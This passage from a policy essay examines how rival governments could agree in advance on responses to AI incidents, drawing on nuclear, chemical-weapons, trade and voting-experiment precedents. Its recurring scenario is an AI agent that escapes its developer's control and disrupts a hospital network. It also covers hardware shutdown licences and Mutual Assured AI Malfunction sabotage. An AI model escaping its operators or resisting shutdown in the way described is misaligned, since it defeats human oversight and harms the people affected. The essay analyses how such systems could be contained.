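NASA therefore did not have to use its authority to make the final decision. That authority may have helped persuade Russia to negotiate, but Tito was flying on a Russian rocket to a Russian module, so a ruling from the chair could hardly have stopped the launch. Russia and the United States also needed each other, since Russian engines kept the station in orbit and American solar panels supplied most of its power. Neither could leave without risking its own investment.

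Washington and Beijing are unlikely to accept each other as chair. They could divide the role, with each making the final decision about servers on its own territory, but this would give the developer's government its veto back. If the injured country decided instead, it could halt its rival's models on weak evidence. The space station's rule that a partner may hold off acting on its own equipment would not help either, because that equipment is usually what the others want switched off in an AI incident.

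### When the outvoted member ignores the decision or leaves

The strongest argument for the veto was that an outvoted power will not comply and may walk out. North Korea is the best example. In February 1993 the IAEA's Board demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. About two weeks later North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June, but left the IAEA in 1994, renounced the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

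Iran stayed in the treaty after the Board reported it in 2006, but stopped allowing the wider inspections it had accepted voluntarily. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the following day, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors lost access. The bombing is a more likely reason for the suspension than the vote.

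Great powers have behaved differently when a majority defeated them in a case about another state. Russia stayed in the OPCW after losing the votes on Syria in 2018 and 2021, and after failing for the first time, in November 2023, to win a seat on the organisation's Executive Council. Leaving would have deprived it of a voice and access to information, while the decisions required nothing from Russia except money. There is no comparable case of a great power accepting a majority's order to shut down something valuable of its own.

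Powerful members may leave even a weak authority. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after Trump gave notice, although the organisation had no power to overrule it. He cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic, other governments' political influence over it and the size of American payments.

Still, the United States, Russia and China all joined the chemical weapons treaty knowing that two-thirds of its members could outvote them, which counts against the claim that great powers never accept such a rule on security. But the OPCW cannot expel a member, as Syria Direct notes, and all three countries have vetoes in the Security Council, where it can take the most serious cases. The treaty therefore lets a majority decide who broke the rules but leaves the great powers in control of any enforcement against themselves.

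A larger AI body could divide its decisions in the same way. A majority, or a panel of experts, would decide what the agent did, whose it was and how dangerous it remained. Without the outvoted government's help, members could then block the agent's traffic, refuse to host it and bar its developer's products from their markets. These measures could put real pressure on a company that sells worldwide. They would matter less between the United States and China, because the leading American developers already keep their models out of the Chinese market.

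## Agree the response beforehand and let it take effect unless stopped

A government that refuses to suspend its own company's model during an incident might have agreed to the same suspension a year earlier, when the faulty model was just as likely to be its rival's. In the earlier example, a suspension left the developer's country 2 worse off and the other country 28 better off. A government that thinks it is equally likely to be in either position would gain 13 on average by agreeing beforehand to suspend. It can expect to gain unless it thinks the faulty model will come from its own country more than 93% of the time.

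Agreeing beforehand also saves time, because duty officers can carry out an order that their leaders have already approved. And it makes obstruction easier to see. A reluctant government has to break a promise to obstruct an automatic response, whereas under a consent rule it only has to withhold its agreement and can claim to be studying the evidence.

Governments have some idea who is likely to cause incidents, though. The United States has most of the leading developers and may expect its own models to be at fault more often. If half of all alerts are false, the 93% falls to 72%, because a false alert also harms the country whose model is suspended. Fearon's argument about delay also applies here, but the delay would come before an incident, when waiting does less harm.

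### From the trigger to the review

Suppose the agreement applies when an AI agent from one country runs without permission in a hospital network in the other. The hospital's government sends an alert with the addresses involved and a sample of the traffic. Within an hour, the developer's government must order the company to stop that agent, disconnect the test environment and preserve the logs. The order covers one agent rather than the company's whole service, so a mistake would do little harm.

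The agreement must also say who can cancel the order. If the developer's government can cancel it alone, the alert is only a request. If both governments must agree to cancel it, the hospital's government can refuse until it gets a concession on something else. A neutral engineer on call could cancel the order when the alert is plainly unfounded, without giving either rival control over the decision.

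A time limit, say 72 hours, raises the same problem. If the order lapses unless both governments extend it, like emergency changes under the MIRI draft treaty, the developer's government regains its veto when the 72 hours end. If the order continues until both agree to lift it, the other government can keep its rival's company under the order by refusing to agree. The engineer could also make this decision, extending the order only if the agent is still dangerous.

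Within about a month, reviewers would check whether the alert was genuine, whether the measure worked and whether the trigger needs changing. They could also penalize a government for raising an alert in bad faith.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The request goes to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council at the same time. The director-general checks that the request is in order and passes it to the accused country at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The Council can cancel the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. It has 12 hours to do so, needs the votes of three quarters of all its members, and cannot delay the inspectors while it deliberates.

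The Council has 41 members, so cancelling an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine vote against cancelling, abstain or are absent. A two-member body, such as one between the United States and China, could not copy this rule, because excluding both parties would leave nobody to vote. The two countries would have to let every alert take effect or give outsiders the power to stop one.

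No country has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. One likely reason is that members have less confrontational options. Article IX encourages them to first ask the other country for an explanation, which it must provide within 10 days. In October 2021, 45 countries used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. They were dissatisfied with the reply, but none of them requested an inspection. Members can also separately request an investigation of an alleged chemical attack, for which the OPCW can deploy a team in under 24 hours (International Peace Institute, 2017).

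Accusers have reasons to hold back, too. They must give the information behind their suspicion, which may expose a spy or show what their satellites can see. The accused country may shield sensitive equipment and can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and may face an inspection in return. These explanations are plausible but hard to test, since governments rarely publish their reasons for doing nothing.

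Some of these reasons would matter less in the hospital case. The hospital's government can point to visible damage, so it needs to reveal less intelligence, and it wants help at once. A government that suspected its rival of a secret training run would be in much the same position as one that suspects a hidden chemical plant.

### The Iran deal's 24-day clock

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), attached to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015), set deadlines for disputes over suspicious sites. The IAEA first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification, and this stage had no deadline. If the answer was inadequate, the agency could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way of settling the matter. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants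 had 7 days to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by five votes. Iran had 3 more days to do it.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had exactly the five votes needed. The JCPOA's *Annex IV* set no quorum for these decisions, so a member could not block one by staying away, as Russia later did in the New START commission. But the deadline ensured only that the commission would take up the matter. If fewer than five members agreed, Iran had no advice to carry out and the inspectors stayed outside. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four Western members needed a vote from Russia, China or Iran itself.

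As far as is known, the commission has never settled an access dispute this way. In 2020 the IAEA used its ordinary powers to request entry to two sites and waited about seven months. Critics of the deal had said that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up a site. The deal's defenders replied that traces of nuclear material would remain, but deleted computer logs may leave no traces.

### The return of sanctions

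The deal had a stronger mechanism for serious violations, which diplomats called snapback. A participant with a complaint first had to go through about 35 days of talks. It could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to adopt a resolution to *keep* the old UN sanctions lifted. If the Council adopted nothing, the sanctions returned. Any permanent member could veto the resolution, so Britain, for example, could make the complaint and then veto the only measure that would stop the sanctions. Russia and China could normally have vetoed sanctions on Iran, but they could not use their vetoes to stop the old sanctions from returning.

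Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day period in August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on the required resolution to continue sanctions relief, submitted by South Korea as Council president. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that it needed nine votes and received four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. A week later the Council rejected a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deal by six months, which also received four votes, according to UN News' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September without anyone using a veto.

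The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and snapback would have expired with it. The three governments therefore had to start the procedure by mid-September or lose it, which may have pushed them to act sooner. An AI agreement with a fixed end date would create the same pressure.

Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia argued that the European governments and the United States had broken the deal and so lost the right to invoke snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. On this view, the old sanctions lapsed for good on 18 October. Iran took the same position on the resolution in a letter of 2 December 2026, reported in Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

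The right to start the procedure had already caused a dispute in 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. It argued that it still had the right because the resolution listed it by name as a participant, but thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected this argument. An AI agreement would have to specify when a member loses the right to raise an alert, and who decides.

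The sanctions have not brought the inspectors back either. In October 2026 the IAEA still could not verify Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). War explains much of this, but Iran had also warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying. A government also has less reason to cooperate after a penalty is imposed than while it can still avoid one.

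### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Before 1995, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. The founders of the World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the rule. A ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the government that won, agrees to reject it, and members have never done so. The same rule covers setting up a panel and authorising retaliation against a government that ignores a ruling. Arbitrators can limit the retaliation, so the winner cannot impose a large penalty for a small breach.

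A losing government could first appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. It had seven members, who served four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. Appointing them required ordinary consensus. The United States complained that the body was exceeding its powers and missing its deadlines, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. Two members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, which left one member, too few to hear a case.

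Since then, a government that loses a case has been able to keep the panel's decision from taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot rule. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. The European Union, China and several other members set up a substitute appeals process among themselves in 2020, but the United States did not join. Reverse consensus had worked for almost 25 years before the appeals body lost its ability to rule.

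### Restrictions tied to capability thresholds

Some AI developers already have policies that set out how they will test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and commit them in advance to a response if it crosses a given threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators make such policies compulsory.

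China has a voluntary framework to build on, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Under it, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs extra protection and oversight before work continues, and one that crosses a "red line" can face restrictions on further development or release. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that current models have not reached, and to estimate when models might reach it. California has required large developers to publish and follow a comparable framework since January 2026.

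Rivals could therefore agree on a joint version without inventing much. The two governments would choose a few capability thresholds as red lines, and developers in either country could not release a model that crossed one until outside testers were satisfied with its safeguards. But governments can more easily guess whose model will cross a red line first than whose agent will escape by accident. While American developers lead, a red line would usually restrict them first, so Washington has less reason to accept red lines than rules on accidents. Developers also run most of the tests, and could avoid triggering the rule by testing less thoroughly.

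Chinese law divides an emergency into four phases, and Zhang and colleagues place these policies in the first (prevention and preparedness) and second (monitoring and early warning). The incident with the hospital's agent is already in the third, response and rescue. A threshold might have kept the agent from running with weak safeguards, but it provides no instructions for stopping the agent.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

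A government and a company must still carry out an automatic order. James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a way around this in their 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check that the chip's use complied with agreed rules. Several parties could hold the digital keys needed to change those rules.

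One possible rule is a licence that expires. The chips work for a fixed period, say a week, and then stop unless enough key holders sign a renewal, so nobody has to order a shutdown. The number of signatures required determines who can stop the chips by refusing to sign, and how often they would stop by accident. The table assumes that each signer misses one weekly renewal in a hundred, independently.

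| Who holds keys | Signatures needed to renew | Who can stop the chips | Accidental stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Both | Either government | About one a year |
| United States and China | Either one | Only both together | One in about 190 years |
| United States, China and a neutral body | Any two | Any two | One in about 65 years |
| Five countries | Any four | Any two | One in about 20 years |

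If both governments must sign to keep the chips running, each can shut down its rival's data centres by not signing, which neither is likely to accept. If one signature is enough, the developer's government can keep its own chips running even if the other objects. The neutral body avoids both problems but, like the neutral expert, ends up deciding every disputed case.

A weekly licence could also let the hospital's agent run for up to seven days after a refusal. Hourly licences would stop it sooner but would give the signers far more chances to miss a renewal. A lapsed licence stops everything on the chip, perhaps including another hospital's records system, unless the secure processor can stop one model alone.

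The scheme works only on chips built for it, and data centres already hold millions that were not. Suspicion is another obstacle. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chips it sold there, which Nvidia denied. China would be unlikely to welcome chips with a declared shutdown mechanism unless it held a key and could inspect the design.

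### False alarms and alerts in bad faith

A response that starts without a decision will sometimes start by mistake. The harm depends largely on how quickly someone can recognise the mistake and undo it. Suppose the suspension in the earlier example lasts a week and only one alert in ten is real. Suspending the model for the full week every time loses the two countries 3.7 per alert on average. If investigators can identify a false alarm after one day and lift the suspension, each false alarm does only a seventh of the harm, and the countries gain 1.7 per alert on average. This assumes that the developer hands over its logs at once and that its losses build up evenly, but customers might leave after the first day and not come back.

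Bad-faith alerts are harder to deal with. A competitor might exaggerate a minor fault, or hijack a rival's agent to cause the incident it then reports. Requiring evidence with each alert would stop only the crudest attempts.

Under the chemical weapons treaty, if the Council finds afterwards that a country abused its right to an inspection, it can consider making that country pay some of the cost. An AI agreement could go further and require compensation for the suspended company's losses. It could also give each government a small number of automatic alerts a year and restore any that proved genuine.

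However, if mistaken alerts carry strong penalties, a government that is only 60% sure an incident is real may stay silent. The unused challenge inspections suggest that even mild risks can deter accusers, so the agreement should punish deliberate abuse and tolerate honest mistakes. The reviewers' hardest job would be telling the two apart.

### Obstruction at the next step

Russia and China could not stop the sanctions on Iran from returning, so they obstructed the committee meant to oversee them. The committee agrees its reports by consensus, and all fifteen Council members must agree on its chair. Samuel Zbogar, the Council's president in December 2025, expected trouble forming the committee "because you need a consensus", as quoted in Iran Daily's *UNSC president*. In 2026 Russia and China opposed the committee's draft report, the experts nominated to support its work and changes to the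 sanctions list, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). In March they also held up the Council's programme for the month. They could not prevent a briefing on the committee's work, because members can settle the agenda by a procedural vote, which cannot be vetoed. Eleven members voted to hold the briefing and two voted against.

The quarrel spread to unrelated business. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported that by August the Council had gone eight months without agreeing who would lead any of its committees, the longest such delay in its history. In September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate. Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions themselves remained fully in force, according to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (The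 National, 2026). She was correct on the British reading of the law, but the Council no longer has experts to report on who is breaking the sanctions.

The nuclear deal's rules on sales of nuclear equipment to Iran are another example. Once the Joint Commission recommended a sale, approval was automatic unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days. But a working group had to consider the sale first, and one member's objection there could block it. Two other members could then take the matter to the full commission, which needed consensus.

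Anyone drafting an AI agreement would therefore have to find every later step that needs consent, such as appointing the engineers on call, paying them, giving them access to logs and updating the triggers, and set a default for each. Experts could stay in office until the members agree on successors, last year's budget could continue, and a meeting could go ahead without an absent member. The first of these defaults would have let the Appellate Body keep working after 2019, though the United States might then have ignored its rulings or left the WTO.

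Defaults like these make it harder to obstruct a response quietly, but somebody still has to act. In the hospital case, the developer's government still has to send the order to its company, unless the chips can enforce the stop. If that government doesn't send the order, the hospital's government has to rely on what it can do alone.

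## Keep the right to act alone

The hospital's technicians can disconnect the admissions system in minutes, and their government can order internet providers to block the agent's traffic. Neither step requires the developer's government to cooperate. Every joint arrangement depends at some point on the rival's cooperation, and a government whose hospitals are failing will not wait for it. The UN Charter of 1945 addresses a similar problem. A veto can stop the Security Council from acting, so Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself against an armed attack until the Council has acted.

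The right to act alone may also make rivals cooperate. The developer's government has a reason to agree to a milder response if it expects the injured country to otherwise take drastic action alone. The strength of this argument depends on whether the injured country would act on its own networks or on its rival's.

### Steps at home

Under international law, a government is largely free to isolate systems on its own territory. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as barring the developer's products, if no trade agreement forbids them.

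Domestic law can be a bigger obstacle. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that if an AI system escaped its operator's control in the United States, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut off its electricity. Officials might not know where the system was running, and on-site backup power could keep it going, as it did for data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

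A foreign government therefore has reason to doubt that Washington could stop an escaped agent promptly even if it wanted to. This doubt strengthens the political case for acting abroad but does little to change the law.

### Legal limits on acting abroad

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A missile strike on a data centre is plainly force. Many governments judge cyberattacks by their scale and effects, so a cyberattack that destroyed machinery would probably count as force too. The hospital's government could claim self-defence only if the outage amounted to an armed attack, which is hard to argue when a company's test agent has escaped by accident.

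Striking before any harm has occurred is harder still to justify. Governments that accept self-defence before an attack generally require that the attack be imminent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter.

Below the level of force, a state can take countermeasures, acts that would normally breach its obligations but are lawful in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. Countermeasures must:

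- target only the state responsible, and aim to make it comply;
- be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible;
- follow a demand that the other state comply and, unless the matter is urgent, an offer to negotiate.

Retaliation is therefore lawful only if the developer's government has done something wrong itself, and a company's accident is not normally a government's act. The government may still have breached its duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state, although governments disagree about how this duty applies to computer networks. After a warning from the hospital's government, the developer's government can't claim that it didn't know. But a government that retaliates against the wrong state commits a breach of its own, even if the mistake was honest.

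If no state is at fault, a government can plead necessity. It must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and that the act did not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Briefly disabling one foreign server to save a hospital network might qualify, but shutting down a data centre that also runs another country's hospitals almost certainly would not.

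### How a threat changes the bargaining

In the earlier example, suspending the faulty model left country A 2 worse off and country B 28 better off, so A vetoed it. Suppose B could disable the model without A's consent. Such an attack would prevent the same damage, 8 to A and 30 to B, but cost A 25 in lost business and destroyed equipment. B would lose 2, as in a suspension, plus an expected 15 from retaliation. Compared with nobody acting, the attack would leave B 13 better off and A 17 worse off. B would therefore attack if A vetoed the suspension, so A agrees to it and loses only 2. The threat ends the deadlock, and the two countries jointly gain 26 without any payment from B.

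The threat is useful only as long as B does not have to carry it out. If the incident were real, an attack would leave the two countries together 4 worse off than letting the faulty model run. If the alert were false, an attack would leave them 37 worse off, even counting the 5 that B's companies gain by taking A's customers. B would still attack if it thought the incident was more than 48% likely to be real.

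A can respond by threatening harsher retaliation. If B expects to lose more than 28 from retaliation, attacking is worse for B than doing nothing, and A regains its veto. But if B's threat remains credible, B can demand more than a suspension, since A would give up as much as 15 beyond the suspension to avoid the attack.

The threat also gives A a reason to hide faults. Under the consent rule, A could admit a fault and then refuse to suspend the model. Now A loses 2 if it admits a fault, but if it hides the fault, it loses 2 only if B finds out and demands the suspension. B would have to penalise concealment as well. If B discovers one hidden fault in four, the penalty must exceed 6 for A to do better by admitting faults. The largest penalty B can impose is 15, which is not enough if B discovers fewer than about 12% of hidden faults.

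A can also gain by prolonging the talks if it expects B to become less able to act, perhaps because A is moving its servers somewhere safer. B knows this and may attack before the talks end.

Purely defensive steps have a milder effect. If B can cut itself off from A's networks, that only reduces what A can demand for a suspension, so A has much less to fear from admitting a fault. But good defences can make both sides more willing to wait. In Fearon's model, if isolating their systems cuts each state's loss during a stand-off from 50 a year to 5, the expected delay grows from about two weeks to about four and a half months, and each state still loses nearly 2 in total.

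### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for using such threats concerns AI projects that have not yet caused an incident. In early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a condition they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start.

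*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive to retaliate, but MAIM does not depend on that ability to retaliate.

They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. A country that did this first could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. States would respond in escalating steps, the early ones giving the rival a chance to stop: covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities.

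For this to work, each side must be able to see roughly what the other is building and doing. It would watch chips, data centres and the work of leading scientists, at first mainly by spying. Inspections and checks on the location of chips could be added later. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them. An exposed data centre is easier to attack, so its owner has less hope of racing ahead safely.

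Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a path to agreement. Wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and the threat gives each a reason to let the other monitor it.

### Can rivals see the line being crossed?

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could observe enough of a rival's AI progress, because better algorithms can matter as much as chips and are much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed far less computing power than American models. A government might also attack by mistake after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. Spying adds to the danger, because a government whose laboratory has been penetrated can't tell whether the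 intruder came to monitor its progress or steal its secrets.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals would improve visibility. They are right about the first point, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a circularity in the second. A state needs to see its rival's project to make a credible threat, yet under MAIM the threat is supposed to persuade the rival to reveal the project. A declared policy of sabotage also gives governments a new reason to hide their work, just as country A had reason to hide its faults.

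A government must also know when a project has gone too far. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare AI development to slicing a salami, because it advances in small steps and no single step seems to justify an attack the way a nuclear launch would. MIRI also expects AI's contribution to AI research to grow gradually, and warns that very little time may remain to react once a fully automated research effort is running.

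Hendrycks and Khoja expect such an effort to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't require a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no one seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. This ambiguity may work because a national blackout is sudden and obvious, but ambiguity helps less when the forbidden activity resembles ordinary research until a late stage.

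### Would sabotage work, and would it stop there?

MIRI thinks sabotage would usually only delay a project. Developers can restart training from an earlier saved version, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. These were only a few games, but a government hoping for world dominance might well put up with delays.

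Larger attacks might do more damage, but threats to carry them out are less believable. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. They argue that escalating threats would push the rival towards less dangerous research methods and make it spend money on protection. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, others would know its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of sending warnings, but it is much weaker than the claim that sabotage will deter a bid for dominance.

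The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Each side may think the other is about to attack its project and strike first. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a formal model. In the model, mutual cooperation brings the two countries the most economic growth, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the option of striking first to the model makes the rivalry less stable.

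How a state responds to a rival's AI depends heavily on how much advantage its leaders believe that AI gives. Fearon contends in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a country with far better AI could not safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If so, the rival has less reason to attack first. In the same collection, Karl Mueller replies in effect that a false belief can start a war as easily as a true one. RAND exercises reported in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) support his concern. Participants who thought the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed normal government procedures.

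Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival racing for superintelligence is the aggressor, so sabotage is self-defence, and they expect international norms to change as governments grasp the danger. They may, but under current law a research project is not an armed attack. The UN Charter also prohibits threats of unlawful force, so a government could break the law just by announcing that it would bomb a data centre.

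The comparison with Iran is also less encouraging than they suggest. After the attacks of 2025, international inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites, so everyone, including the attackers, knew less about what remained there. A strike on an AI project could likewise end the transparency that MAIM needs.

### Resilience, restraint and prior consent

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would protect, disperse and duplicate its own systems so that no first strike could succeed. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when an attack would look necessary. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) also argues for making American AI systems and defences resilient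 enough to withstand a crisis without restricting AI progress.

American analysts still consider intervention, however. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing human-level AI. It also calls for a diplomatic channel with China on AI. The two recommendations are compatible in principle, but Chinese officials who read both may wonder whether the United States will use information they send through the channel to choose targets.

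A promise of restraint like Mazarr's would not help the hospital if an escaped agent kept attacking it from servers abroad. A joint agreement could cover this case. Each government would have a short time to stop an escaped agent on its own territory. If it failed, the injured country could disable the agent there, within limits both had agreed in advance. The other state's consent would make this lawful where a unilateral intrusion might not be. Close allies might accept such a clause, but Washington and Beijing almost certainly would not, because each would be letting its rival's cyber forces enter its data centres.

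## Does a veto stop the responses that are needed?

Majority voting and the right to act alone appeal mainly to people who expect vetoes to block needed responses. Supporters of consent answer that a veto mostly stops decisions nobody would have carried out, and that talking settles most of the rest. Laboratory experiments can test part of this dispute, because the experimenter can assign different voting rules to similar people and compare the results. Evidence from real organisations is more realistic, but their members chose the rules themselves, often for reasons that also affect how easily they agree.

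### Votes on evidence

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the jury model with students in groups of three or six. Each group had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. The "guilty" jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the "innocent" jar held three red and seven blue. Each student privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and its color indicated the correct jar 70% of the time.

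The model predicts that under unanimity, students whose ball points to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. The students did so a little over a third of the time in groups of three and nearly half the time in groups of six. But the groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The study's explanation is that people make mistakes. Some students voted to acquit even after seeing a guilty ball, and under unanimity one such vote prevents a conviction.

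Suppose nine in ten students with a guilty reading vote to convict, and so do half of those with an innocent reading. A group of six that must be unanimous then convicts 6% of innocent defendants but only 23% of guilty ones. If the students voted honestly and four votes were enough, they would convict 7% of the innocent and 74% of the guilty. An incident body that needed every vote would therefore err mainly by failing to act, as the veto's critics fear.

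Adding a separate veto option to the ballot can reduce the problem. Bouton and colleagues tested their rule with this option in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2017), and groups of students made better decisions with it than under unanimity. The students evidently did not veto whenever they had doubts.

Talking appears to help more. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups of nine students make similar guesses under simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Members' interests matched in some groups and conflicted in others. Without discussion, results differed clearly between the rules, much as theory predicts. When students could message each other before voting, these differences shrank and groups did better under every rule. Most students wrote to the whole group and truthfully reported what they had seen.

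This is the best laboratory evidence for the consent view. It also suggests that people with conflicting interests may be more honest than the theory of strategic talk predicts. But a student loses very little by admitting to a blue ball, whereas a government that admits its company's agent caused the outage may face lawsuits and sanctions.

### Bargaining over who gains

Members who agree on the facts can still disagree over the terms of a response. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that if a voting rule requires too few votes, a decision may harm the members who opposed it, but if it requires everyone to agree, each member can hold out for better terms and the group wastes time and effort haggling. They expected sensible people to accept something less than unanimity if they did not know which side of future disputes they would be on.

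In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg tested whether people hold out. Groups of three Oxford students had to divide £20. One of them, picked at random, proposed a division and all three voted. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the computer picked a proposer again.

In the standard model of this game, the first proposal should pass under either majority rule or unanimity. A member who expects an equal chance in the next round expects to get a third of the £18 then left, or £6, so an offer of £6 buys that member's vote. The proposer needs one other vote under majority rule and keeps £14, but needs both other votes under unanimity and keeps £8.

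Some proposals in the experiment did fail, and more often under unanimity. Part of the reason is that unanimity requires more acceptances. If each of the two other members would accept an offer 80% of the time, it fails 4% of the time when one acceptance is enough and 36% of the time when both must accept. But Miller and Vanberg also found that an individual student was more likely to reject a comparable offer under unanimity. If that lowered acceptance from 80% to 70%, the offer would fail 51% of the time. But unanimity also produced more equal divisions, and everyone received something.

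In a later experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused extra delay in both small and large groups. They had expected the extra delay to be greater in large groups, but it was not.

Giving only one member a veto also slows a group down. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) again used groups of three, some of which lost 5% of the money after each failed proposal while others lost half. Groups with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than groups without one, and the members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had it.

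A veto should be worth less when delay does more harm. In the standard model, if each member is equally likely to propose, the veto player gets an average of 84% of the money when a failed round reduces its value by 5%, and 43% when a failed round halves it. An emergency weakens the veto player's bargaining position because the veto player loses from waiting too. In the hospital case, however, most of the harm from waiting falls on the hospital's country, so urgency weakens the side that wants action.

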